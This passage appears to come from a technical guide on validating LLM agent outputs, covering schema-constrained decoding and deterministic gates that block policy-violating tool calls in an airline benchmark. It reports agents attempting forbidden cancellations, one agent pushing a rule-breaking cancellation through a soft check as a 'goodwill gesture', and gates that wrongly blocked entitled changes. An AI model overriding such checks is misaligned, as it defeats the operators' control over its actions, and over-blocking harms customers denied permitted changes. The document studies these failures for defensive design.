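The next table shows this at three points in the refund record. The probabilities are illustrative, and each word or number counts as one token.

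| Record so far ends with | Model's probabilities | Blocked | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"type": "` | `certificate` 0.90, `voucher` 0.10 | `voucher` | `certificate` 1.00 |
| `"passengers": ` | `2` 0.55, `"` 0.40, `3` 0.05 | `"` | `2` 0.92, `3` 0.08 |
| `"amount_usd": ` | `300` 0.70, `200` 0.30 | nothing | unchanged |

In the second row, the quotation mark would have begun the string "two". The legal tokens have a total probability *Z* of 0.60, so masking raises the probability of `2` from 0.55 to 0.55/0.60, or 0.92. In the third row, the mask has no effect because both amounts are legal.

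Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, used this arithmetic to prove that masking does not make a correct answer less likely. If the correct answer *Y* has *T* tokens and the legal tokens at step *t* have total probability *Z*ₜ, then

P(*Y* with masking) = P(*Y* without masking) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

with the product running over all *T* steps. No *Z* exceeds 1, so the probability of *Y* stays the same or rises. The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer and that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, which is reasonable when software has to read the result.

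Masking also makes wrong answers that fit the schema more likely. In the table, the probability of `3` rose from 0.05 to 0.08. As with blocked citation markers, this can hide errors, because an output that validation would have rejected for writing "two" may now have the right type but the wrong number. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write 89,000 in a field that doesn't allow commas. With the comma blocked, the model might add zeros after 89 and produce 890000.

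Even a perfect mask does not guarantee a complete record. A model may reach its length limit partway through, as in the first faulty output above, or refuse the request. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* tells developers to handle both cases in their code. It also distinguishes the feature from the older "JSON mode", which ensures valid JSON but does not enforce a schema.

### Partial support for schemas

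JSON Schema has dozens of keywords, and no constrained-decoding tool in Geng and colleagues' study enforced all of them. They collected 9,558 schemas from public code repositories, function-calling data and other real sources, and tested six tools on most of them. A tool can support a schema in three senses:

- Declared coverage: the tool accepts the schema without an error.
- Empirical coverage: the tool accepts the schema, and the output generated in the test satisfies it.
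- True coverage: the tool permits every output that satisfies the schema and blocks every output that does not.

Testing can't measure true coverage, because a schema usually permits infinitely many records. The researchers generated one output per schema and checked it with a separate validator. They divided empirical coverage by declared coverage to get the compliance rate, which estimates how far a developer can trust a tool that has accepted a schema.

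On simple function signatures, the four open-source tools had an empirical coverage of 93% to 96%, against 90% for a model without constraints. The tools differed far more on GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields:

| Tool | Declared | Empirical | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
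| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |

XGrammar accepted the most schemas of the five tools, but fewer than half of its outputs on those schemas were valid. OpenAI rejected most schemas but produced valid output for every one it accepted. OpenAI was tested with its own model and the open-source tools with a small Llama model, so their results are not directly comparable. Outlines lost many points because it exceeded the limits of 40 seconds for compiling and 40 seconds for generating.

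The researchers also ran the open-source tools on the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid records. A tool is under-constrained if it permits an invalid record and over-constrained if it blocks a valid one. XGrammar was under-constrained in 38 of the suite's categories and Guidance in one, but XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only three categories, compared with 25 for Guidance. A compile error is safer for a verification layer because the developer sees it before release.

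The earlier coverage figures are for late 2024 versions of the tools, which have changed since. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports a September 2026 test in which both Outlines and XGrammar produced valid records on all 14 schemas with all five models. Those schemas were written for the test and were much smaller than those in the hard GitHub set, so the result does not replace the earlier figures. Average compilation time was 4 to 8 milliseconds for XGrammar and 2 to 5 seconds for Outlines.

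### What hosted services enforce

Commercial providers support different subsets of JSON Schema. OpenAI enforces `pattern` and limits on numeric values and list length. It requires every field to be in the `required` list and every object to forbid extra fields, and it returns an error if a strict request uses an unsupported schema. A schema may have up to 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting. The limits used to be 100 fields and five levels, according to *Measuring Maximum Depth and Object Properties in Structured Outputs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

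For Claude models, Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* notes that the schema cannot limit the size of a number or the length of a string. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries work around this by moving keywords such as `minimum` and `maxLength` from the schema into the field's description for the model to read. In some languages, the libraries also validate the reply against the original schema. For the airline's record, the rule that `passengers` must be at least 1 would constrain an OpenAI model while it writes, whereas a Claude model would get the rule as advice and only a later check would enforce it.

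Other services leave more to the developer. Databricks' *Structured outputs* states that the company's model services do not enforce length or size limits and that a schema can have at most 64 keys. dottxt, a competing vendor, reported in February 2026 that Google's Gemini silently ignored schema properties it did not support. This is especially dangerous because the developer gets no error and the output may look right for weeks.

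A developer should validate the finished output against the full schema even when the provider promises to enforce it. Validation takes little time compared with generation and catches violations of any schema rules the provider didn't enforce. It also keeps working if the developer changes providers.

### The constraint tax

Enforcing a schema can also affect whether the content is correct. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) defines the constraint tax as the accuracy lost when a program enforces a schema, compared with a baseline such as asking for JSON in the prompt. The tax is counted as zero if accuracy rises.

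The main experiment tested three small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems with exact answers, such as counting balls in a box or tracking who holds a key. In the enforced mode, the schema allowed the models to output only the answer.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
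| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the schema hardly changed the share of usable correct records, but it made failures harder to detect. Validation would have rejected 38.5% of the outputs produced by prompting alone. It would have rejected almost none with the schema enforced, although nearly nine in ten of those valid records were wrong.

Ray's second experiment is closer to what the airline does. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. Ray tested it with prompting and with the schema enforced, and every record was valid in both modes. Executable accuracy, the share of records that would have created the right entry, was 91.5% with prompting and 48.0% with the schema enforced. In one case, the request was for 30 minutes with Leo,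 and the record was correct except for a `duration_minutes` of 180, which a calendar would have accepted. Of the 104 failures in the enforced mode, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error.

A mask that blocked only invalid records would not easily explain this result, because the prompted model already produced a valid record every time. The decoder may also have blocked some valid records, for example by fixing the field order or spacing, or the prompts may have differed. Ray does not isolate the cause and treats the model, prompt, schema and serving software as one system. The serving software can affect accuracy, since one of the other models changed in accuracy when Ray ran the same schema on a different serving engine.

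### Studies in which constraints helped

Chavan found the opposite pattern with models of similar size. The five models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the 14 tasks included generating records, calling functions and extracting data from receipts and business cards. Enforcing the schema made every record valid. It also usually improved the content, scored here from 0 to 1:

| Model | No constraint | Outlines | XGrammar |
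|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The constraint helped most clearly with a receipt, where two models had found the right prices but written them as text, such as "$4.98". It forced them to write numbers instead. The constraint could not supply content that a model had left out. One task called for a web search followed by an email, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call in every mode. The record was still valid because the schema required only one call. Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls and got full marks, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

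Part of the disagreement comes from what the models did without constraints. Chavan's models often put the right content in an invalid record, so enforcing the schema made that content usable. One of Ray's three models did the same, and it also gained accuracy. But most of Ray's main tasks required reasoning, and an answer-only schema left no room for intermediate steps. On two-step arithmetic, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. Neither explanation fits the calendar task, which mostly involved copying details and where the records were already valid without the schema.

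In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. They gave six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters the same prompt with and without a mask, on three reasoning tasks in four formats. Of the 72 combinations, 39 showed a statistically significant change. In 36 of these, the change appeared when the prompt asked for the format without masking, and in the other three it appeared only with masking. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and the mask lowered it by another 1.6.

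Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt and format stayed the same, models consistently did better with both the format and simple facts about the answer enforced than with no constraints. Most of the gain came from enforcing the facts. For example, the schema required exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names.

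### Evidence on larger models

Small models struggle to reason and format at once, so these losses may not carry over to the models that most companies use. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss in three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. The first two did slightly better with an enforced JSON schema than with free text. GPT-5.4-nano also handled JSON, but its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points under an enforced XML grammar. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which the grammar allowed but which did not answer the question.

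*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt asked for JSON. The schema was long, with separate fields for the known values, the approach and each step, and about half of the answers hit the 2,048-token limit. Accuracy recovered to 84.0% when the limit was raised to 8,192 tokens. With a light schema that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, accuracy was 90.3%, slightly above free text in the same batch of tests.

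Removing the reasoning field lowered some models' scores much more. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 56.3% with free text, 58.7% with the light schema and 17.0% when the record had only an answer field.

Fan's results for the strongest models tested are less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems with free text and 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on the hard mathematics with either format, but only 60% and 63% in two later reruns with the long schema. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. Fan tested prompted schemas, JSON mode and tool calls, but no decoder that strictly enforces a schema.

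The evidence therefore supports using schemas with capable models, provided that the model can reason before it fills in the schema and has enough tokens to finish. None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026. A developer can test those models by running the same few hundred requests with and without schema enforcement and counting the records that are valid but wrong. Measuring only the share of valid records would have given 100% for both of Ray's calendar runs.

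### Reasoning first and packaging later

Ray's advice is to "reason free, constrain late". In a smaller test with four models, asking for the answer first and packaging it afterwards gave 40.7% usable correct records, against 26.8% for the answer-only schema. A developer can arrange this in several ways:

| Method | How it works | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two calls | The first call answers in plain text, and the second turns the answer into a record | Roughly twice the tokens |
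| Switch within one call | The model writes freely, and masking starts when it signals that it has finished | Needs control of the decoder |
| Built-in thinking | The model reasons in a hidden passage before it writes the record | Depends more on the model and task |
| Reasoning field | The record's first field holds the working | The working has to fit inside the format |

Lee and colleagues compared two of these on their 72 combinations. Using two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and worsened it in two, while built-in thinking improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11. Nguyen and colleagues found that switching within one call added fewer than 15 tokens. With two calls, the second can still copy a value wrongly, so code should compare the figures in the record with those in the plain answer.

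If the record includes the model's reasoning, the order of the fields matters. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation placed after the amount cannot improve the amount. OpenAI's service writes fields in the order the schema lists them, so the developer can put the reasoning first.

### Choosing fields and values

A required field forces the model to write something even when the conversation does not contain the answer. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) cites a study by Iwanowski and Gahbler in which models required to report object positions in a fixed structure invented objects to fill it. If a customer has not said which booking a complaint concerns, the schema should permit `null` or "unknown" so that the model does not have to guess, although it still may. When the model returns one of these values, the layer should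 request the booking from the customer.

OpenAI's service requires every field to be present, so a developer can make a field optional only by allowing it to be null, as with the type `["string", "null"]`. If the field also has a list of permitted values, that list must include `null`. OpenAI's own example leaves it out, so a standard validator would reject the `null`.

Lists of permitted values are among the most useful constraints, and code can build them for each request. If the list for `reservation_id` contains only the logged-in customer's bookings, the model cannot name anyone else's. Building a list for each customer slows responses somewhat, because each new list changes the schema. Anthropic compiles a schema on first use and keeps the result for 24 hours, so it would often have to compile a new one. A list also needs an entry for cases the developer did not foresee. Nguyen and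 colleagues' proof holds only if the schema permits the right answer. If a list of request types has no entry for lost luggage and no "other", the model has to misclassify a request about a lost suitcase.

A schema should have few free-text fields, and no program should act on their content, because almost any string satisfies them, as the email that read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." did. Several providers do not enforce `maxLength`, so the layer should check the length itself. Length limits matter for cost, and because a long explanation can use up the tokens that the rest of the record needs.

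The best way to prevent a wrong value is often to remove its field. For a customer with two bookings, the record could shrink to these fields, all required:

```json
"properties": {
  "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
  "request": {"type": "string",
              "enum": ["compensation", "cancellation", "other", "unknown"]},
  "reservation_id": {"type": ["string", "null"],
                     "enum": ["R4821", "R5077", null]}
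}
```

Code then looks up the booking, finds two passengers and a cancelled flight, and calculates $200. The $300 error cannot occur, because the model no longer writes an amount. The model can still choose R5077 when the customer meant R4821, and both are valid. The assistant can catch that mistake by showing the customer the route and date of the chosen booking and asking for confirmation before continuing.

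## Checking a tool call before it runs

A tool call can satisfy its schema and still break the airline's rules. The draft's call to `cancel_reservation` for R4821 would pass even a schema that permits only the customer's own bookings, because the call doesn't show that the travellers have already flown the outbound leg.

### Permissive and self-enforcing tools

The harm a rule-breaking call can do depends on the tool. A self-enforcing tool checks the rules itself and returns an error if the call would break them. In the retail part of τ-bench, the tool for exchanging items confirms that the order exists and has the status "delivered", that each new item is available and is the same kind of product, and that any gift card used for payment covers the difference in price. If a check fails, the tool returns a message such as "Error: non-delivered order cannot be exchanged" and changes nothing.

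A permissive tool carries out any well-formed call. The benchmark's tool for cancelling flights works this way, so a call with R4821 would cancel the partly flown trip and report success. *Reason Less, Verify More* calls this a silent policy violation. The database is now wrong, but no error appears in the log, and the agent may tell the customer that the cancellation succeeded.

A tool can enforce some policy rules but not others. The retail exchange tool doesn't check whether the order belongs to the customer in the conversation or whether that customer agreed to the exchange, although the policy requires both. A developer therefore has to compare each tool with the policy, rule by rule, to find which rules it doesn't enforce.

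### The cancellation gate

A gate supplies a check that the tool lacks. It is a function of three inputs:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

A gate reads the database but never changes it, and it calls no model. The pseudocode below shows a gate for cancellations. It includes business class and travel insurance as grounds for cancelling because they are in the full τ-bench policy, although the five retrieved passages left them out.

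```python
def cancellation_gate(tool, args, db):
    if tool != "cancel_reservation":
        return ALLOW
    b = db.booking(args["reservation_id"])
    if any(s.flown for s in b.segments):
        return REJECT("Part of this trip is flown. Transfer to a human agent.")
    if db.now - b.booked_at <= 24 * HOURS:
        return ALLOW
    if any(s.cancelled_by_airline for s in b.segments):
        return ALLOW
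    if b.cabin == "business":
        return ALLOW
    if b.insured:
        return REJECT("Insurance may apply. Transfer to a human agent.")
    return REJECT("No ground for cancelling applies.")
```

The gate rejects the call for R4821 because it finds a flown outbound segment. Suppose the member's other booking, R5077, is an economy trip booked six hours ago. The gate allows the same call with only the booking number changed to R5077, because that booking has no flown segment and is less than 24 hours old.

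The test for flown segments must come before the grounds for cancelling. Otherwise, R4821 would pass because the airline cancelled its return flight. Insured economy passengers may cancel for health or weather reasons, but the reason is in the conversation, which the gate does not read, so the insurance line sends these cases to a person.

Even a gate that follows the written policy closely may not match what the organisation accepts in practice. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, wrote a similar gate for the same airline but removed its rule about flown segments because the benchmark's reference solutions contradicted it. An airline that finds such a conflict has to choose between the written rule and its practice before a programmer can encode either.

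### The order of the checks

The cancellation gate assumes that the booking exists, so other checks have to run first. A layer can put its checks on a call in this order:

| Check | Example of a call that fails |
|---|---|
| Known tool | `refund_seat_fee`, which is not among the agent's tools |
| Valid arguments | `cancel_reservation` without a booking number |
| Identifiers that exist and belong to the customer | `cancel_reservation` for R9999, which is not in the database |
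| Values within range | A $300 certificate for two passengers, when the limit is $200 |
| Permitted change of state | `cancel_reservation` for R4821, which is partly flown |
| Confirmation by the customer | `cancel_reservation` for R5077 before the customer has agreed |

Each check relies on the ones before it, since code cannot look up a booking's flown segments without a valid booking number. Confirmation comes last so that the assistant never asks the customer to approve an action the layer will then reject.

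*LeanGuard* tests every tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. With five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, it stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 534 named a tool that did not belong to the agent, mostly functions on the customer's own phone, and 17 had invalid arguments. Another 268 concerned a record that did not belong to the customer, and 338 tried to change something without the customer's confirmation. A call could fail more than one check, but at least 1,079 were well-formed calls to the agent's own tools, so schema validation would have passed them. Many of these came too early, for example before the agent had identified the customer, and catching them requires rules about past events.

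Confirmation is the hardest item in the table because it happens in conversation. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, point out that a gate that sees only a call's arguments cannot tell whether the customer agreed, and that searching the chat for set phrases fails when people word things differently. LeanGuard's design avoids reading the chat:

1. Code builds a proposal containing the tool, its arguments and the current state of the booking.
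2. The customer sees the proposal on a screen that the model does not control, and confirms it.
3. The gate allows a call only if it matches the confirmed proposal exactly and the booking has not changed since.
4. The call uses up the confirmation, so a second call needs a new one.

*NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates, also makes each confirmation valid for only one change. In LeanGuard's tests, a language model replaced the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, a source of error that a real button would remove.

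LeanGuard also records an approved call before the tool runs. If the tool times out, nobody knows whether the call succeeded. The record prevents the agent from repeating the call and, for example, sending the same certificate twice.

### What the model learns from a refusal

When a gate rejects a call, the layer returns a message in place of the tool's result, and the model continues from there. For R4821, the message could be:

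```json
{"status": "refused",
 "rule": "no_cancellation_after_departure",
 "reason": "The customer has flown segment 1 of R4821.",
 "next_step": "transfer_to_human_agents"}
```

In one of Zhang, Kweon and Han's test conversations, a simulated customer asked to cancel a booking that met none of the grounds for cancellation, and the agent tried to cancel it. The gate blocked the call and returned a message with the rule and the reason. The agent then explained to the customer why each ground did not apply, and passed the task.

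LeanGuard compared messages that explain why a call was blocked with a bare notice that the call had not run. The explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because the models repeated themselves less. For 9.1% of refused actions, agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the action, up from 5.5% with the bare notice. Both shares are low partly because many refused actions were forbidden whatever the agent did next. Task success was 70.9% with explanations and 68.9% with the bare notice, a difference that could be due to chance.

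A clear error message doesn't always stop a model from repeating a bad call. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a model that sent the same malformed call four times, although each refusal named the missing fields. The study suggests that keeping the failed call in the model's input may encourage repetition. The layer should therefore count refusals and transfer the customer to a person after two or three for the same request.

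The refusal also has to be final. Zhang, Kweon and Han tested a softer check that refused a forbidden call once and returned the reason with a notice that an identical second call would go through. The agent repeated nine refused calls, and eight still broke the rules when they ran. In one case, the agent wrote that a colleague had given the customer a verbal assurance and that "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture".

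### Four gates on an airline benchmark

*Reason Less, Verify More* measured how gates affect performance on whole tasks. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. They worked through each of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-Bench five times, first without gates and then with four gates. A task counted as solved if the final result passed the benchmark's check. Without gates, 78% of the observed failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error.

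| | Without gates | With four gates | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, 250 trials each | 29.6% | 42.0% | +12.4 points (4.0 to 21.2) |
| Replication, 750 trials each | 30.8% | 43.1% | +12.3 points (4.1 to 21.3) |

The replication used new random seeds, so the gain did not depend on one lucky set of seeds. But it used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had written the gates from the policy that governs those tasks, so the results don't show how well the gates would work on new requests.

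The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved on all five attempts from 8% to 26%. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, the agent solved it in all 16 runs, because the gate used facts from the database instead of using the customer's account. No set-up without the gates solved it more than once in 16 runs.

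If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly on tasks where they rejected something. On the 26 tasks where they did, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

The researchers then audited each gate by comparing the calls it had blocked with the benchmark's reference solution. A block counted as correct if the reference solution did not make the blocked change.

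| Gate | What it blocks | Firings | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancelling an ineligible booking | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent has not looked up | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | Charging wrong baggage fees or removing bags | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

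The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, so it mostly stopped changes the customer was entitled to. A programmer could easily miss this because the gate was deterministic, came from the written policy and belonged to a set that raised overall success. Only auditing each gate separately exposed the fault.

The cancellation gate's perfect score is based on 161 firings, but these came from repeated runs of the same tasks, so they are not 161 independent cases. The audit does not cover forbidden cancellations that the gate let through. It also counts a block as correct even if the gate gave the wrong reason, as long as the model solution avoids the change.

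*Reason Less, Verify More* credits the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. When the researchers removed one gate at a time from a set of five, success fell by 2 points without the cancellation gate and rose by 3 to 6 points without any one of the others. Differences this small may be noise, given the wide intervals around the main result. The cancellation gate's precision and how often it fired are stronger evidence for it.

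The result is weaker for a more capable model, GPT-5.2, which went from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same four gates. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody repeated the test. The gates fired in 43 of 250 trials, so GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes, but on three tasks where they fired, it did worse with the gates than without them.

### When gates add little

The study included two tests in which the researchers expected gates to make no difference. The first used eight retail tasks whose tools already reject most forbidden calls. Success fell from 40 of 64 trials without gates to 37 with them. The drop could be due to chance, though much of it came from a bug that made the gates block corrected calls the tools would have accepted. The second used the multi-step function calling test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where bad calls generally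 return errors. A gate that checked calls against the tools' schemas was never triggered in 200 cases, and success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it.

LeanGuard's results by subject follow the same pattern. With explained refusals, success fell by 7.9 points in retail but rose by 2.4 points in airline tasks and 2.5 in telecom. An airline that owns the tool can put the rule inside it, which protects the booking from every program that calls the tool. Separate gates make more sense for tools another company owns and for rules that concern only the agent, such as the need for confirmation.

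A gate is useful only if the tools are permissive and the agent attempts something forbidden. Zhang, Kweon and Han tested their airline gate with two models. In 24% of conversations, Qwen3-235B tried to break a rule that code could check, and the gate raised its success rate from 39% to 54%. Qwen3.6-35B did so in only 3.5% of conversations, and its change from 73.0% to 75.5% could be chance. The smaller model tried to break rules less often, so size is a poor guide to whether an agent needs a gate. The developer can find out by replaying logged calls through the gate and counting the rejections.

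Gates can do net harm to a model that already follows the rules. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which generates Python gates from a policy, on the same 50 airline tasks. They counted the tasks that each model solved on all four attempts:

| Model | Without gates | With ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% |

Without the gates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused correctly on 23 of the 24 tasks that called for a refusal, so the gates could add at most one more. On the 26 tasks that required a change to a booking, the number it solved fell from 13 to 5 because the gates blocked legitimate changes.

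Kang and colleagues' checker, a language model that reads the whole conversation, raised the three scores by 12, 6 and 12 points. This supports using a language model to check rules about what the customer said or agreed to, but not to read a departure time from a database. Zhang, Kweon and Han's gate blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions, so a coded check can avoid blocking too much if someone first tests it against legitimate calls.

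### Why a blocked call is not a finished task

Even with the gates, GPT-4o-mini failed about two thirds of its trials on the tasks where the gates fired. A gate prevents a wrong change, but the agent still has to find the right one. On one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) warns that an earlier step can also leave the agent in a position it can't recover from. Suppose a customer wants to replace one trip with another. The agent books the new trip first, and the gate then blocks the cancellation of the old one. Both decisions follow the rules, but the customer has paid for two trips.

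He et al. have the model write a plan before it calls any tool. A verifier checks every path through the plan against the rules, and a monitor still checks each call when it runs, since the model may depart from the plan. On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, the method's average success was 1.7 times that of the best alternative, with no violations of the formal rules.

A simpler precaution is to run the gates early, which code can do because they change nothing. When the agent looks up a booking, the layer can add to the result a list of actions the rules would currently refuse. Zhang, Kweon and Han tried this without any blocking, and Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 52%, close to the 54% it reached with the gate. It still made four forbidden changes, compared with 26 without help and none with the gate. The airline could use both, so that the assistant is warned before booking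 the new trip that it can't cancel the old one.

These rules cannot catch some wrong calls. In 38 of the 57 conversations where Qwen3.6-35B made a wrong change, the action was permitted and only its details were wrong, such as the flight or payment method. The database shows that the customer may change flights, but not which flight the customer asked for. Asking the customer to confirm the details gives them a chance to notice the mistake.

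### AgentSpec, a language for rules

Gates written as ordinary functions become hard to review once there are dozens of them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language in which every rule has the same three parts. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The check is a list of conditions, all of which must hold for the rule to apply. The enforcement is what happens then. The airline's rule about flown trips might look like this:

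```
rule @no_cancellation_after_departure
trigger cancel_reservation
check
    any_segment_flown
enforce
    invoke_action(transfer_to_human_agents)
    stop
end
```

The language has four responses:

| Response | Effect |
|---|---|
| `stop` | Ends the agent's run |
| `user_inspection` | Asks a person whether to continue |
| `invoke_action` | Carries out an action that the developer chose in advance |
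| `llm_self_examine` | Tells the model which rule it broke and asks for a new action |

The first and third always do the same thing. The other two depend on a person and a model, so a rule that uses either detects a problem deterministically, but how the problem is resolved can vary.

A manager at the airline could read the rule above without knowing Python, but somebody still has to write the function `any_segment_flown`, which is the difficult part. For example, Wang and colleagues' rule to stop a robot from pouring water on a laptop depends on a list of objects that may safely get wet.

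Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. Twelve rules stopped a robot in a simulated home from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks in the test set, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Six rules prevented a collision, a traffic offence or a stranded car in all eight driving scenarios that would otherwise have led to one. For an agent that writes and runs code, the published counts add up to 422 programs written in response to risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 of them, and the researchers, acting as the inspecting user, judged 58 of those harmless and let them run. Checking the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents took about 10 to 25 seconds per task.

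An AgentSpec rule describes what to stop, so an action that no rule mentions goes ahead. LeanGuard instead refuses any call that no rule permits. If the airline added a tool, for example one that merges two bookings, the agent could use it at once without restrictions under AgentSpec, but under LeanGuard it could not use the tool until somebody had written a rule for it. LeanGuard's default is safer for tools that move money or delete records, and AgentSpec's is adequate for tools that only look things up, provided that they return nothing private.

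## Turning written policies into rules, including rules about past events

Most organisations write their policies in prose, so somebody has to translate each requirement into code before a gate can enforce it. The airline policy in τ²-Bench has 1,242 words, and a programmer who coded it by hand would have to revise the code whenever the airline changed the policy. *MENTOR* (2026) cites studies in which even experts struggled to turn written procedures into formal constraints.

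A language model can draft the rules quickly but makes mistakes. On one benchmark reviewed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from prose into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### From a sentence to a rule

*NOMOS* presents a compiler in which a model drafts the rules and ordinary code checks them. Each rule has a condition, the tools it guards, the policy sentence it came from and a type, either "forbidden" or "precondition". A forbidden rule blocks its tools while the condition holds, and a precondition blocks them until the condition holds. If a fact is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through and a precondition blocks it, so the compiler favours preconditions for confirmation and authorisation.

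The compiler works in four passes:

1. Parse: code splits the policy into clauses and records the section each came from.
2. Extract: a model maps each clause to candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times.
3. Resolve: code compares each candidate with the available tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones. A majority vote across the five attempts removes unstable candidates.
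4. Materialise: code writes out the surviving rules with a report of every repair and rejection.

For example, the model turns "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a forbidden rule with the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy`, guarding the tool `update_reservation_flights`. Code then confirms that the tool exists and takes a `reservation_id`, which the condition needs. Code also derives the rule's type from the condition, so the model never chooses it. When the researchers let an earlier version word rules freely, some rules were inverted and blocked the permitted case.

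Programmers still have to write the conditions once for each domain. They wrote 34 for the three τ²-Bench domains, each with code to evaluate it, a list of the arguments it reads and a list of the tools that can satisfy it. The compiler can then reuse the conditions when the policy changes.

### Rules that cannot work

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. But the agent authenticates users by calling `find_user_id_by_email` or `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. The rule blocked those tools too, so no conversation could have got past its first step.

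Code can detect this deadlock without interpreting the policy. Let *T* be the tools that a rule guards and *E* the tools that can satisfy its condition. The compiler replaces *T* with

*T* \ *E*

which is *T* without the members of *E*, and rejects the rule if nothing remains. The repaired rule still protects orders and accounts but leaves the two authentication tools available.

The other structural checks are equally simple. The table counts the candidate rules with each defect:

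| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation before a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the guarded tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Guards "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

After the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. To see what the checks prevented, the researchers compiled a second set of candidates with every check turned off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the 5 retail rules could not function.

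These checks are still necessary when a stronger model writes the rules. A frontier model wrote a rule requiring authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could be used, but the airline domain has no authentication tool. The gate dropped the rule on loading; otherwise, it would have refused every call.

The compiler checks each rule separately, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules that each block the tool the other needs. It also cannot check whether a working rule has the right meaning.

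### Replaying rules over recorded conversations

One rule compiled for a telecom company ran without errors but misstated the policy. The policy required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

*NOMOS* catches such rules by running them over recorded conversations in which the agent worked without a gate. It considers only conversations where the agent completed its task, and calculates a refusal rate for each pair of rule and tool:

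refusal rate = calls the rule would have refused / all calls to that tool

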